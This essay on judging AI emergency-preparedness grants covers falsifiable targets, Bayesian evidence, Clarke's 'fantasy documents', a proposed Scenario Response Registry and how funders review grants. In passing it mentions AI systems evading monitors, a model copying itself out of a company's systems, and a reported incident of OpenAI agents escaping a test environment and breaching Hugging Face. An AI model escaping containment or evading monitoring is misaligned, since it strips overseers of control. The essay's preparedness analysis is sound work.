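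People have long argued this way about disasters. Jackson's 2008 paper for RAND mentions the view that a country can "never know" whether it is prepared until disaster strikes, and will therefore "always need more" spending. Investigators can almost always find something more that responders could have done, so almost any response would fail by that standard, and the failure could be used to justify any budget. Jackson prefers to ask how well the system performed given what people expected of it and had paid for. Somebody has to state those expectations beforehand. For example, a city must decide whether it wants to be able to fight one fire at a time or ten before anyone can say whether its fire service is good enough.

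### Popper's idea of falsifiability

The philosopher Karl Popper began thinking about this problem in Vienna in 1919. In *Science*, Popper (1957) recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who had never seen the child but explained the case at once by his theory of inferiority feelings. Adler said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler had presumably now added this case to that experience.

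Popper then imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men feel inferior. One needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the other that he dares to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any human behaviour that did not fit the theory. Its admirers took this as its great strength, but Popper came to see it as a weakness.

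Einstein's theory of gravitation was different because it implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If the 1919 photographs had shown no such shift, they would have counted against the theory. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who did not hold the theory would have expected to fail. He also warned against rescuing a failed theory by reinterpreting it, which he accused Marx's followers of doing.

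A claim of robustness that fits every outcome doesn't help a funder choose between projects. The claim can still be true, and a grant application is not a scientific theory. Popper himself thought that much of what Freud and Adler said was important, even though he considered their theories unfalsifiable.

People can easily mistake an untested claim for an untestable one. "Our work makes society more resilient to AI" is untestable as it stands, because nobody has said what they would see if it were false. "Somebody will answer the hotline within ten minutes on a public holiday" may never have been tested, but calling the hotline on a public holiday would test it. Popper counted Einstein's theory as falsifiable from the start, even though the instruments of the time could not test it conclusively.

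Claims about probabilities are harder to show wrong. If an applicant says that a hotline works 90% of the time, even fifty unanswered calls in a row would not strictly contradict the claim. The funder and applicant can agree beforehand to treat very unlikely results as a refutation. Suppose the funder will make 20 calls and reject the claim if five or more go unanswered. Assuming the calls are independent, a line that works 90% of the time would fail the test about 4% of the time, and a line that works only 60% of the time would pass about 5% of the time.

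This works for phone calls because the funder can make plenty of them, whereas a major AI emergency may happen once or never. Sarma and colleagues describe the same difficulty with forecasts of artificial general intelligence, which nobody can score because the event has not happened. They suggest running forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. Funders can similarly judge preparedness work by smaller events that happen sooner.

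### What "useful on any timeline" predicts

Advocates therefore have a good reply to the charge. A project can help in many futures only if it has certain properties, and people can check most of those properties without waiting for a catastrophe. For an emergency office, the important ones are probably speed, authority, skill and use:

- **Speed:** staff can get a warning to a minister within, say, two hours.
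- **Authority:** the ministry's lawyers will confirm in writing that the duty officer may call an emergency meeting.
- **Skill:** staff can tell a software fault from a system evading its monitors when an outsider gives them examples of both.
- **Use:** other agencies already bring the office their smaller problems.

The claim that a project will help "on any timeline" also has consequences that evaluators can check. If the project is supposed to help should AI arrive very soon, a usable first version should exist within a few months. If it is supposed to help in twenty years, it should be able to survive the loss of its founder or a change of government, which most countries will have within five years. If it is supposed to help when the danger comes by an unforeseen route, its staff should cope reasonably well with a scenario they haven't seen before. A project that fails all of these tests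 is not robust, whatever happens with AI.

The reply doesn't fully solve the problem, because an office could pass every one of these tests and still be useless in a real catastrophe. But if the office has passed, its advocate is asking a funder to accept only one uncertain inference, from small trials to a large event, rather than the whole claim on trust.

### Which evidence should change a funder's mind

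Under Bayes' rule, how much a piece of evidence should change our belief that a plan is good depends on how much more likely that evidence is if the plan is good than if it is bad. If half of 200 emergency plans are good, and good plans pass a test 80% of the time while bad ones pass 30% of the time, we expect 80 good plans and 30 bad ones to pass. A funder's confidence in a plan that passes should therefore rise from 50% to about 73% (80 out of 110).

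Now suppose the evidence is a published document. Good teams publish one 95% of the time, and bad teams 90% of the time. Of the 185 plans with a document, 95 are good, which is 51%, so the document barely helps the funder distinguish good plans from bad ones.

The table applies the same calculation to other evidence. All the rates are invented, and the funder always starts at 50%.

| Evidence | Chance if the work is good | Chance if it is bad | Confidence if it happens | Confidence if it does not |
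|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan passes a demanding test | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| The team publishes a document | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| A year passes without an emergency, and the work was meant to prevent one | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| A year passes without an emergency, and the work was meant only to respond to one | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| The response to a real emergency goes well | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |

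On these numbers, a quiet year and a published document are equally strong evidence about preventive work, and it would take about 18 of either to equal one passed test. *Risk and Crisis Management* points out that managers can struggle to justify their jobs when prevention succeeds. That difficulty is a good reason for managers to arrange tests, rather than for funders to accept quiet years as a substitute.

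The test has to be hard for a bad plan to pass. If bad plans passed 75% of the time, a pass would raise the funder's confidence to only 52%. With the original rates, though, tests can bring people with very different starting views closer to agreement. After three independent passes, a sceptic who started at 20% would reach 83%, and an enthusiast who started at 80% would reach 99%.

A bad response to a disaster is only weak evidence that the plan was bad. Eriksson and McConnell (2011), in *Contingency planning for crisis management*, argue that successful planning does not guarantee a successful response, and that poor planning does not always lead to a poor one, because many things that influence a response cannot be planned for. In the table, a bad response lowers confidence in the plan from 50% to 36%, so the funder should not dismiss the plan on that basis. Finding out which steps failed,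 and whether the plan had covered them, would be much more informative than the overall result.

Bayes' rule also shows what is wrong with the director's explanations. Before the test in the first row, the funder sees a 55% chance of ending at 73% and a 45% chance of ending at 22%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 50%, which is where the funder started. For any test, this average equals the starting confidence. If calm, disaster and surprise would each make the director more confident in the office, the director should have been more confident already, and waiting to see what happens can't provide any support.

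### Lee Clarke's "fantasy documents"

Some organisations write plans that could not work and then treat them as promises. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls these plans "fantasy documents" and argues that their main purpose is to persuade audiences that experts have a dangerous system under control.

Guillén (2001), a review of the book, describes several of its dozen or so cases. Planners on Long Island proposed to evacuate a densely populated area after a nuclear accident, although emergency workers might well have gone home to look after their families. The US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war specified who would replace dead managers and what transport would be available. In the early 1980s, members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills after such a war.

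Clarke got the idea from the Exxon Valdez, the tanker that ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) examined the oil spill plan of Alyeska, which ran the Alaska pipeline for seven oil firms. Its 248 pages were mostly maps and lists of equipment. State regulators had insisted that the plan cover a large spill, so Alyeska added two pages on a spill of 8.4 million gallons, which it called "highly unlikely".

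Those two pages assumed light winds, low waves, good visibility, flawless communications and full cooperation between agencies. Crews would surround the ship with floating barriers, called booms, within five hours and eventually recover about 65% of the oil. Only 5% would remain in the environment.

On the day of the spill, responders had 4,000 gallons of oil dispersant and needed nearly 500,000. Workers had unloaded the booms from the only barge that could carry them, and reloading delayed it by ten hours. Alyeska's full crew took at least 14 hours to arrive, and it took another 21 hours to get booms around the ship. The weather was excellent for the first two days, with the calm seas the planners had assumed.

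Clarke thinks the plan was hopeless for a spill of that size, because no amount of boom could have contained the oil, though some people told Clarke that the strategy was sound and the organisations had been too slow. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, written during BP's 2010 spill, Clarke says that nobody had ever recovered even 20% of a spill on open water, which supports Clarke's view. The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in fairly sheltered water, where success is possible, and applied them to a huge one. Clarke suspected that BP had done something similar for deep water, but did not yet have the evidence.

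Alyeska's plan was falsifiable, since it gave times, volumes and percentages. Anyone who compared the stock of dispersant with the amount needed could have shown that the plan would fail. But the regulators approved it and, according to Clarke, never demanded realistic tests. Precise numbers therefore protect a funder only if somebody checks them. The case also shows that demanding a plan can produce a fantasy, since the two pages existed only because the state had asked for them. An AI company required to explain how it would recover an escaped model could easily respond in the same way.

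Guillén complains that Clarke wavers between saying that fantasy documents change nothing and saying that they increase the danger by making organisations less vigilant. Guillén suspects that they do increase it, but wanted better evidence. Clarke also chose striking cases, so they can't show how common such plans are. And Clarke accepts that realistic planning has reduced the harm from several disasters, which raises the question of how to tell a realistic plan from a fantasy in advance. If "fantasy" just means a plan that failed, Clarke's theory, like the director's claim, cannot be shown wrong.

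Clarke does provide a usable test, though, which is whether the planners' promises rest on any experience. For each promised step, a funder could ask for the closest thing anyone has done. A team with an AI containment plan might be able to point to a cloud company that shut down thousands of stolen accounts in an afternoon. If the closest example is a discussion in a meeting room, the promise is a guess. Brown and Eriksson (2008), in *A plan for (certain) failure*, observe that most organisations have to produce plans anyway, and that the plans reassure policymakers and the public. Reassurance has some value, but a funder who wants a better response should avoid funding a plan that only reassures.

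### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose an applicant writes, "Our hotline will strengthen society's ability to respond to AI emergencies, whenever they come." The table turns this claim into predictions for an invented grant that begins on 1 January 2027.

| Property | Prediction | Date | It fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A trained person answers at least 16 of 20 unannounced calls within ten minutes | 30 June 2027 | Five or more calls go unanswered |
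| Authority | The duty officer can call a meeting of ministries without further permission, and does so in a drill | 31 December 2027 | There is no written authority, or the meeting takes more than three hours to begin |
| Skill | Staff correctly sort at least 24 of 30 invented reports, half of them harmless faults and half signs of a system evading control | 31 December 2027 | They sort fewer than 24 correctly |
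| Use | At least two real reports lead an agency to do something it can document | 30 September 2028 | Fewer than two do |

The whole claim fails if the hotline misses its speed target or any two of its other targets. One signpost might be a new law that creates a government channel for the same reports. If such a law passes, the funder reviews the grant within a month. Funding ends on 31 December 2029 unless the funder decides to renew it.

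These predictions are risky in Popper's sense, because somebody who sorted the 30 reports by tossing a coin would get 24 or more right less than once in a thousand attempts. A promise to publish a handbook by June would be much less risky, because even a useless hotline could publish one on time. If an applicant offers easy targets, the funder can ask a sceptic how often a bad hotline would meet them, since a target that it would nearly always meet isn't worth having.

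Teams that fail will sometimes blame the test. They may be right, but the funder should distinguish between repairing the project and reinterpreting the result. Suppose a team misses seven calls. If the cause was a badly designed rota, the team can fix the rota and ask for another 20 calls. But if the team only says that the calls came at unrepresentative times, it has changed what it claimed.

The end date is there because preparedness work has no natural finish. A bridge project ends when the bridge opens, but a hotline can stay open indefinitely in case of an emergency. Few people enjoy arguing for closing a project, so the end date requires someone to argue for continuing it instead. However, good staff start looking for other jobs when their funding is about to run out. The funder should therefore decide whether to renew it about a year before it ends, which is why the last prediction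 falls due in September 2028.

### The Scenario Response Registry

A single funder can impose these terms on a grantee but not on an AI company or a ministry. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a way to get similar commitments from everyone who would have to act in an AI emergency. Leading AI companies already publish safety policies that list which dangerous abilities would make them add safeguards or withhold a model. Mengesha argues that these policies deal almost entirely with prevention within one company. Outsiders can't learn from them what the company would do if, for example, a model copied itself out of the company's systems but then failed to improve itself, leaving everybody unsure how dangerous it was.

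Under the proposal, a public authority would keep a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write crisis scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file "if-then" plans that state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The filings would have a standard format and a time stamp, and the authority would look for gaps and overlaps between them.

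The time stamp addresses the director's trick, because nobody could choose an explanation afterwards without contradicting the file. The comparison may be even more useful. If three ministries each planned to rely on the same twelve technical experts, each plan would look fine by itself, and only someone who read all three would notice the overlap.

Mengesha also suggests rewarding better plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Organisations might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. But a company could protect its bond by filing a vague trigger. Suppose it posts $50 million and files a precise trigger that has a 20% chance of being met in a given year. If there is a 25% chance that it would then fail to act, its expected loss is $2.5 million a year. If the trigger is so vague that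 nobody could prove it had been met, the expected loss is zero. The panel would have to mark down vague filings heavily enough to outweigh this advantage, and companies would lobby over the marks.

Mengesha is frank about other weaknesses:

- Organisations may file detailed responses that they have neither the ability nor the intention to carry out.
- Everyone may relax because the plans are on file.
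- The panel may choose bad scenarios, or companies and officials may capture it.
- Badly set triggers can cause false alarms, which make people push for weaker rules, or can miss real harm.
- Somebody has to keep paying for data and analysts, or the system decays into an occasional check that warns nobody.

Companies also have reasons to resist. Clear triggers limit their managers' freedom and weaken their hand in negotiations with regulators and competitors.

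The first of these weaknesses worries me most, because a registry of this kind would probably have accepted Alyeska's plan, which was detailed, on file and approved by the regulators. Mengesha's minimum version of the registry needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises. A tabletop exercise would not have revealed that dispersant was missing, but inspectors counting the stock on site would have. Spot checks would make the registry more expensive, but without them it could become a collection of fantasy documents.

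Secrecy is another difficulty. Mengesha would let the authority restrict the actual filings to the organisations involved, which is sensible for security but prevents outsiders from checking whether those organisations did what they committed to do. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each filing after a fixed delay, with dangerous technical details removed.

Mengesha answers the objection that nobody could enforce the commitments by arguing that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later. The example given is the International Health Regulations, the global rules on reporting disease outbreaks, under which countries' capacity has lagged behind what they promised. Mengesha takes this lag as a reason to start early, but it is at least as good a reason to expect that organisations will file plans they cannot carry out.

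Nobody has yet shown that such a registry would improve a response. Mengesha proposes judging it by whether it measurably improves coordination compared with having no registry. This is a fair standard, and a pilot could test it cheaply. Organisers could run the same exercise with 20 groups and let half read one another's filings first. If those groups agreed on a response no faster, or agreed on worse ones, the case for a national registry would be much weaker.

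### RAND's caution about tripwires

An if-then plan for AI needs a threshold that triggers action, but Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic "trip wires" because of what has happened so far. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years, yet policy did not change dramatically in response to any single milestone. Sarma and colleagues explain that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute what they mean when AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

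This is a serious problem for the registry. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could each pay to avert a shared climate catastrophe. When they did not know where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. Mengesha argues from this result that organisations should reveal their plans to one another. But if nobody can say where the dangerous thresholds for AI are, filing plans will remove only the uncertainty about what others would do.

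However, the historical evidence is weaker than it looks. Governments' inaction when an AI system passed a bar exam shows that milestones do not change policy by themselves, which is roughly what supporters of advance commitments would expect. It doesn't show that governments would have broken a promise to act, because they mostly hadn't made one.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend "explicit triggers for reassessment" in the same study. Their two examples are AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either should make planners revise the assumptions behind longer timelines. This is consistent with the warning, because the trigger leads to a review and leaves the response open. But the second example could cause years of argument. If AI did 70% of the tasks in a laboratory, but those tasks had taken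 only 30% of the researchers' time, people could reasonably disagree about whether it had automated more than half of the research.

Most preparedness projects would do well to use the two sorts of condition differently. Failure conditions should concern the project itself, since anyone can check whether a phone call went unanswered. AI milestones should only trigger reviews, in which a named person has to publish a decision within, say, 30 days of the milestone or of a credible claim that AI has reached it. The decision may be to change nothing, but if none is published in time, the commitment has clearly failed, even if people disagree about what the milestone meant.

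## How funders choose and review preparedness grants

Failure conditions and review dates help only if funders use them to decide what to support and renew. A few funders supply most of the charitable money for AI safety, and they expect to spend several times as much in 2026 as in 2025.

### How much money there is

The table gives public estimates for three large funders. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly spends the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs some funds of its own. The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

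| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | An outside estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Twice the total for the first half of the year |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A guess at its share of a larger budget |

The 2025 figures are fairly reliable, although Coefficient's figure includes only the grants it has made public. The 2026 figures are much less reliable. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reported in September that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion this year, about half of it to global health charities. AI safety funding would reach $1 billion only if it made up all the rest, and Coefficient supports about a dozen causes, so the true figure is probably lower. The OpenAI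 Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion, but that also covers areas such as disease research. Longview's estimate assumes that its donors will give as much in the second half of the year as in the first.

None of the three funders seems to publish the share of its grants that goes to preparedness work, and their categories make it hard to work out. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) sorts the funder's grants into visibility, safeguards and capacity. A test of AI hacking ability that governments use counts as visibility, and a training course for future officials counts as capacity. The name of the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme suggests preparedness, but the programme also covers the effects of AI on young people. Calculating the share would require reclassifying the grants one by one.

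Much of the expected money depends on the value of AI companies. TNW points out that if their shares fell sharply, the budget for checking their systems would shrink too. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people in the field how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One thought 10% was, if anything, too low. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less in such a world.

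That may be true of research on the newest systems, but for preparedness work it is a serious problem. A crash would probably come with slower AI progress, and people who call a hotline useful on any timeline are promising that it will still be there if progress is slow. A hotline funded by AI wealth could close in those futures, so its budget depends on a forecast.

### How a grant gets made

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) describes two and a half years on Coefficient's AI governance team. In passive grantmaking, somebody sends in a proposal, which a grantmaker investigates before writing a recommendation for senior staff. The grantmaker can also ask for a different budget, suggest a new hire or make the second half of the money conditional on milestones. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker decides what is missing and looks for somebody to build it.

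Hazell guesses, with low confidence, that 30 to 60 people in the world do this work full time, and expects them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026. At $1 billion, each person would direct $17 million to $33 million. Hazell spent about a third of working time on other tasks, such as advising grantees. If that is typical, a $500,000 grant gets between half a week and a week of one person's attention on average. That is enough time to read the plan and call some references, but hardly enough to test an emergency line.

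The first step in applying for a grant is usually short. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, began with an expression of interest that should take less than an hour to write. Coefficient promised most applicants an answer within three weeks but offered only limited feedback. Typical grants were $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, with renewal possible if the project succeeded. According to Hazell, Coefficient has since paused the call, partly to free staff for active grantmaking.

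Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures offered about $10 million for work on how countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan can make AI safer, through Astralis's call for proposals *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which has a deadline in October 2026. They promised a final decision within eight weeks and named six outside advisers, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The case for the programme begins with a forecast that AI able to automate AI research will probably exist within a decade, and possibly much sooner. Some of the projects it supports may be useful on other timelines, but the funders created the programme partly because of that forecast.

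Some funders explain individual grants in public. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give money away, describes three grants meant to help governments evaluate advanced AI. It argues that this capacity is worthless if the institutions that use it are dismantled, and worries that political support for the UK's AI Security Institute has weakened. The British government's promise of a further £120 million makes the institute's closure look less likely for now, but whether an institution will last is the right question to ask about any grant of this kind. Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project* makes the case for a grant partly by citing reports on how particular bodies, such as the US National Security Council, could respond better to AI risks. Publishing this reasoning lets outsiders check later whether those bodies changed.

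Other funders pool their judgement. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, assigns each application to one investigator, who scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may score it too, and the fund makes the grant if the average passes a threshold (2.9 when the fund described the system). Lightcone Commons, a platform that recently decided its first round of grants, lets donors rely on shared evaluators and split the cost of a project.

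### The complaint about informal judgement

The fullest criticism of these methods comes from the director of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group that stopped work in 2025 after the main AI safety funders declined to fund it. In seven online posts, the director argued that funders judge governance grants by intuition, favour research over advocacy, and don't tell applicants in advance what they are looking for or explain their decisions.

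The director had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. Those competitions used a written scoring sheet, on which a housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be measured with numbers, and everyone could see the results. The director wants AI safety funders to score applications in a similar way, and to explain in writing any decision that goes against the scores. A search through staff biographies at five AI safety funders found nobody on the AI teams who had made grants at a mainstream foundation.

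Coefficient publishes criteria for AI governance grants, including the applicant's track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, but says that it weighs them "holistically". In its rejection letter to the Center, Coefficient said that the Center's counterfactual impact did not clear an especially high bar, but did not give a score or say where the bar was. Longview said in its letter that there were more promising opportunities than its donors could fund.

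However, rejection letters are poor evidence of how a funder made its decision. Grantmakers write internal recommendations that applicants never see, and a polite letter omits most of their content. The director also had an obvious interest in the matter. But two other applicants complained of the same lack of explanation, and when the director sent a draft to all five funders, none pointed out a scoring system it had missed. The letters do show that an applicant could spend $2 million without learning what its funders would have counted as success.

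A malaria charity can see whether cases fall where it works, so its funders gradually learn which kinds of grants succeed. But *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter on the movement, notes that some of the movement's concerns lie in the future and nobody can study them yet. Experience alone therefore won't teach grantmakers much, and the director thinks they need written criteria to make up for it.

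### Replies from grantmakers

One grantmaker answered that applicants would game explicit targets, for instance by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with junior congressional staff. The director replied that funders can also score the quality of meetings, and that restaurants rarely find it easier to fake a food inspection than to clean the kitchen. This argument works for emergency lines and drills, where a pass is hard to fake, but less well for "influence", where funders would have to make so many corrections to the scoring sheet that they would end up relying on judgement anyway.

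Another reply is that nobody can calculate the value of these projects. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. For example, a hypothetical $2 million project that reduced the chance by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 micro-dooms at a cost of $20,000 each. The manager later decided that such estimates were too difficult and that funders mostly have to make their best qualitative guess. The director thinks that even a rough order of magnitude would help. That is probably too hopeful for a preparedness project's absolute value, because the value formula's results vary so widely, but a funder can often rank two projects that address the same emergency.

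At least one major donor told the Center that it judged the Center's work by estimating how much good its proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. The director answered that the Center's bills were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do much more good. The funder therefore had a criterion, and the two sides disagreed about the estimates that went into it. A bill with a 20% chance of passing that is worth 10 points has the same expected value as a bill with a 2% chance that is worth 100. If both sides had written down their numbers, they could at least have seen whether they disagreed about the bills' chances of passing or about how much good they would do.

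Some readers thought donors could follow an advocacy campaign in much more detail than the series implied. The director agreed, and suggested counting meetings with politicians, press mentions and edits to bills. Edits are the most useful of these, since meetings and mentions only measure effort.

I think the strongest objection to scoring sheets is that they favour applicants who resemble earlier ones. An experienced charity knows how to describe its "needs assessment", while two engineers with a good idea for a shutdown drill may not. But informal judgement has a similar bias, because a busy grantmaker also finds it easier to approve a polished proposal from a familiar group. Written criteria make the bias easier to spot and correct.

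### Hits-based giving

Hits-based giving means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project to train people for AI safety careers. A funder that scored applicants on track record would probably have rejected it. The project started with a cohort of five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It became MATS, which now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security.

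Defenders of this approach think donors who demand proof misunderstand it. *Review of Past Grants*, a forum post, criticised a $100,000 grant for a video game. A commenter who had worked on many such projects replied that most early-stage ventures produce nothing and that $100,000 pays for only two to five months of a good software engineer's time. Donors, the commenter said, should not expect the rigour of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. *We need unhobbled donors* adds that large funders are already fairly good at giving projects their second and third rounds of funding, so smaller donors should start new things.

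A funder that accepts failures still needs some successes, and a few grants won't show whether it can produce them. Suppose that one funder's grants succeed one time in eight and another's one time in 40. After eight grants, the better funder has a 34% chance of having no successes, so a lack of successes means little. After 20 grants, the chance is 7% for the better funder and 60% for the worse one. Outsiders need the whole list of grants to use this test. Hazell names several successes but says that many of the most impressive are too sensitive to describe, and admits that this amounts to asking readers to "trust me bro".

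Funders also need to recognise success. A venture capitalist can see which start-up became valuable, but if an emergency plan prevents a disaster, nobody may notice. The success of MATS is measured in jobs, which are only an indirect measure of safety. Sometimes a real event helps show whether a grant was useful. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to TNW, OpenAI brought in two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, to investigate. Redwood had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient the previous November for research on controlling AI systems. Redwood's chief scientist spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers. The grant was for research, but it supported people who could respond to an unplanned incident. This is better evidence of useful capacity than a publication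 count, although it does not show how much harm the investigation prevented.

Hits-based giving suits the start of a preparedness project better than its later years. If a new hotline fails in its first six months, the funder loses a little money, but if it fails after three ministries rely on it, people may be worse off than if it had never opened. A funder can reasonably start eight such projects expecting seven to fail, but should not keep a bad one open in the hope that it will be the one that succeeds.

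### What donors and outside assessors find

Many donors can't tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. The Berlin think tank Future Matters asked 22 people who take well-paid jobs to give much of the money away, and 13 of them couldn't tell, including four of the six who worked at leading AI companies. The sample is small, but those six presumably know more about AI than most donors, so technical knowledge doesn't seem to solve the problem.

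Jack Lewars, in *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, reports these results and puts much of the blame on donors, who model a grant carefully before paying for it and then rarely check on it. Lewars advises major donors and so has an interest in selling them this kind of help. In one case, a grantee first told a client of Lewars only that it had made 20 policy recommendations. When pressed, it added that governments had adopted a fifth of them, at least in part, which might be a good result.

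Lewars recommends that funder and grantee agree on a handful of written targets before any money is paid, with the grantee's own probability beside each. They then score the targets once a year and keep the failures in the record. This process should take the grantee about half a day. A climate group that Lewars advised gave itself a 25% chance of protecting an energy loan programme, 60% of protecting a tax credit for geothermal and nuclear power, and 65% of passing a bipartisan bill on permits. If those probabilities are right, the group should expect to achieve one or two of the three, so missing one should not count against it. If a group gave every target a 95% chance, that would suggest it had chosen easy ones. The probabilities also help donors judge a fundraiser's promises, because they can discount one that the programme staff gave only a 10% chance.

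Three targets are too few to show whether a group's probabilities are accurate. A funder with 40 grantees, each with five targets, would have 200 targets, enough to check whether events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time.

This method still leaves out what would happen without the grant. Congress might pass the permit bill for reasons unrelated to the climate group. A simple fix is to ask the group for two probabilities that the bill passes, one with the grant and one without it. If the group says 65% and 62%, it is claiming that the grant raises the chance by three percentage points, and the funder can ask congressional staff whether even that is plausible.

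Lewars is right to distrust counts of activity. A reader of the post suggested indicators for different kinds of organisation, such as whether people placed in government were still there after 24 months. Lewars replied by describing an organisation that boasted that one of its people had written a memo on an AI safety decision for the US National Security Council. The administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite about a week earlier.

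Even GiveWell, one of the most careful funders, reviewed very few of its past grants before 2025. When it began reviewing more, it found that some grants had done much better than it had modelled and others worse. Funders of AI emergency plans should expect to be wrong more often, because they have nothing as easy to count as bed nets.

### Valuing an early grant by later funding

Some funders want a faster signal and have borrowed one from venture capital, where early investors gain when later investors pay a higher price. Manifund, which lets selected individuals make small grants quickly, tried this with Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Timaeus does research rather than preparedness work, but funders could apply the same calculation to any new project.

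In August 2023, Manifund's grantmakers gave Timaeus its first funding, $143,000 of the roughly $600,000 it raised that year. In June 2026, Timaeus merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund credited 20% of that, or $32 million, to Timaeus, about 53 times what Timaeus had raised in 2023. On that basis, the first $143,000 had become $7.6 million, more than Manifund's individual grantmakers had given away in total.

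The answer depends heavily on crediting Timaeus with 20% of Resolution. The early grant is worth $1.9 million if Timaeus is credited with 5%, and $19 million if it is credited with half, roughly its share of the founding team. Because charities don't issue shares, the calculation also rests on the assumption that each year's donors bought an equal share.

A more basic problem is that the $160 million measures Resolution's cost, not its impact. The early grant will show a 53-fold return even if Resolution never reduces any risk. A start-up's valuation also begins as investors' opinion, but it eventually depends on whether customers buy the product. *What I didn't expect about being a funder* points out that a non-profit can continue indefinitely without much impact if it tells donors a compelling story. Resolution's funding came from a single funder, Coefficient, so the return mostly measures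 how well Manifund predicted what Coefficient would like.

Finding good projects early is a useful skill for small funders, because large funders miss some of them. Coefficient admits that it was slow to see that technical safety work had become more valuable, and was glad that a smaller fund had already been supporting some of it. But if small funders earned their reputation by predicting Coefficient's choices, they would have little reason to back anything Coefficient overlooks. One proposal would go further by having large funders repay small ones whenever they later support the same project. This would stop small funders from holding back in the hope that Coefficient will pay, which does happen, but it would also reward them for agreeing with Coefficient.

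The founder of Timaeus said the early money let the group start months earlier, which was the money's clearest benefit. Manifund could judge the grant by the number of months gained and what the group did with them, without considering the $160 million.

### Five remedies and what they cost

Funders can reduce several of these problems without waiting for a catastrophe to settle the argument. The table compares five remedies.

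| Remedy | Rough cost | Error it prevents | New problem it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | About 0.5% of grants at a large funder | Staff favour what they find familiar | Applicants write for the scoring sheet |
| Staged grants | Extra staff time at each stage | Money keeps flowing to a project that does not work | Good staff leave while they wait for a decision |
| Paid outside review | About $50,000 for an analyst to run one round | Friends and colleagues judge each other's work | The reviewer may know little about AI |
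| Reviews of rejected applications | A few days a year | The funder never learns what it missed | Hindsight makes some rejections look foolish |
| Choosing the problem before the grantee | $10,000 for each published proposal in one scheme | Nobody applies to solve an important problem | The person hired may not believe in the plan |

The Center's director estimated the first and third costs. A foundation typically spends 11% to 15% of its grants on administration, and the director would put a twentieth of that into designing and explaining criteria. At a funder that gives $100 million a year, this would pay for a couple of full-time staff. At a fund that gives $1 million, it would pay for about a week of one person's time, so a small fund should probably borrow another funder's criteria.

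Reviewing rejected applications is the easiest way for a funder to learn something new. A funder that reviews only the grants it made can find out that it backed bad projects, but not that it turned away good ones. Hazell often saw plausible proposals rejected because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Grantmakers could record whether they rejected each proposal for its quality or for lack of time, then check on 20 of each two years later. Some of the teams will have found money elsewhere, and their results would show what the funder missed. The comparison will be incomplete, because teams that found no funding and gave up will have no results to review.

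Choosing the problem first matters most where nobody is likely to apply. Through *Project Tailwind*, which had launched by September 2026, Coefficient Giving looks for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, pays people for project ideas that they don't intend to run themselves, then helps to find a leader and a funder. A good emergency plan may need one person who understands government procedure and another who can manage a night shift, but funders usually expect a single applicant to do both.

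Outside reviewers are most useful when a funder knows the applicants well, as most will in a field with perhaps 60 full-time grantmakers. The best reviewer for an emergency line may be someone who has run an ambulance control room and has no opinion about AI timelines.

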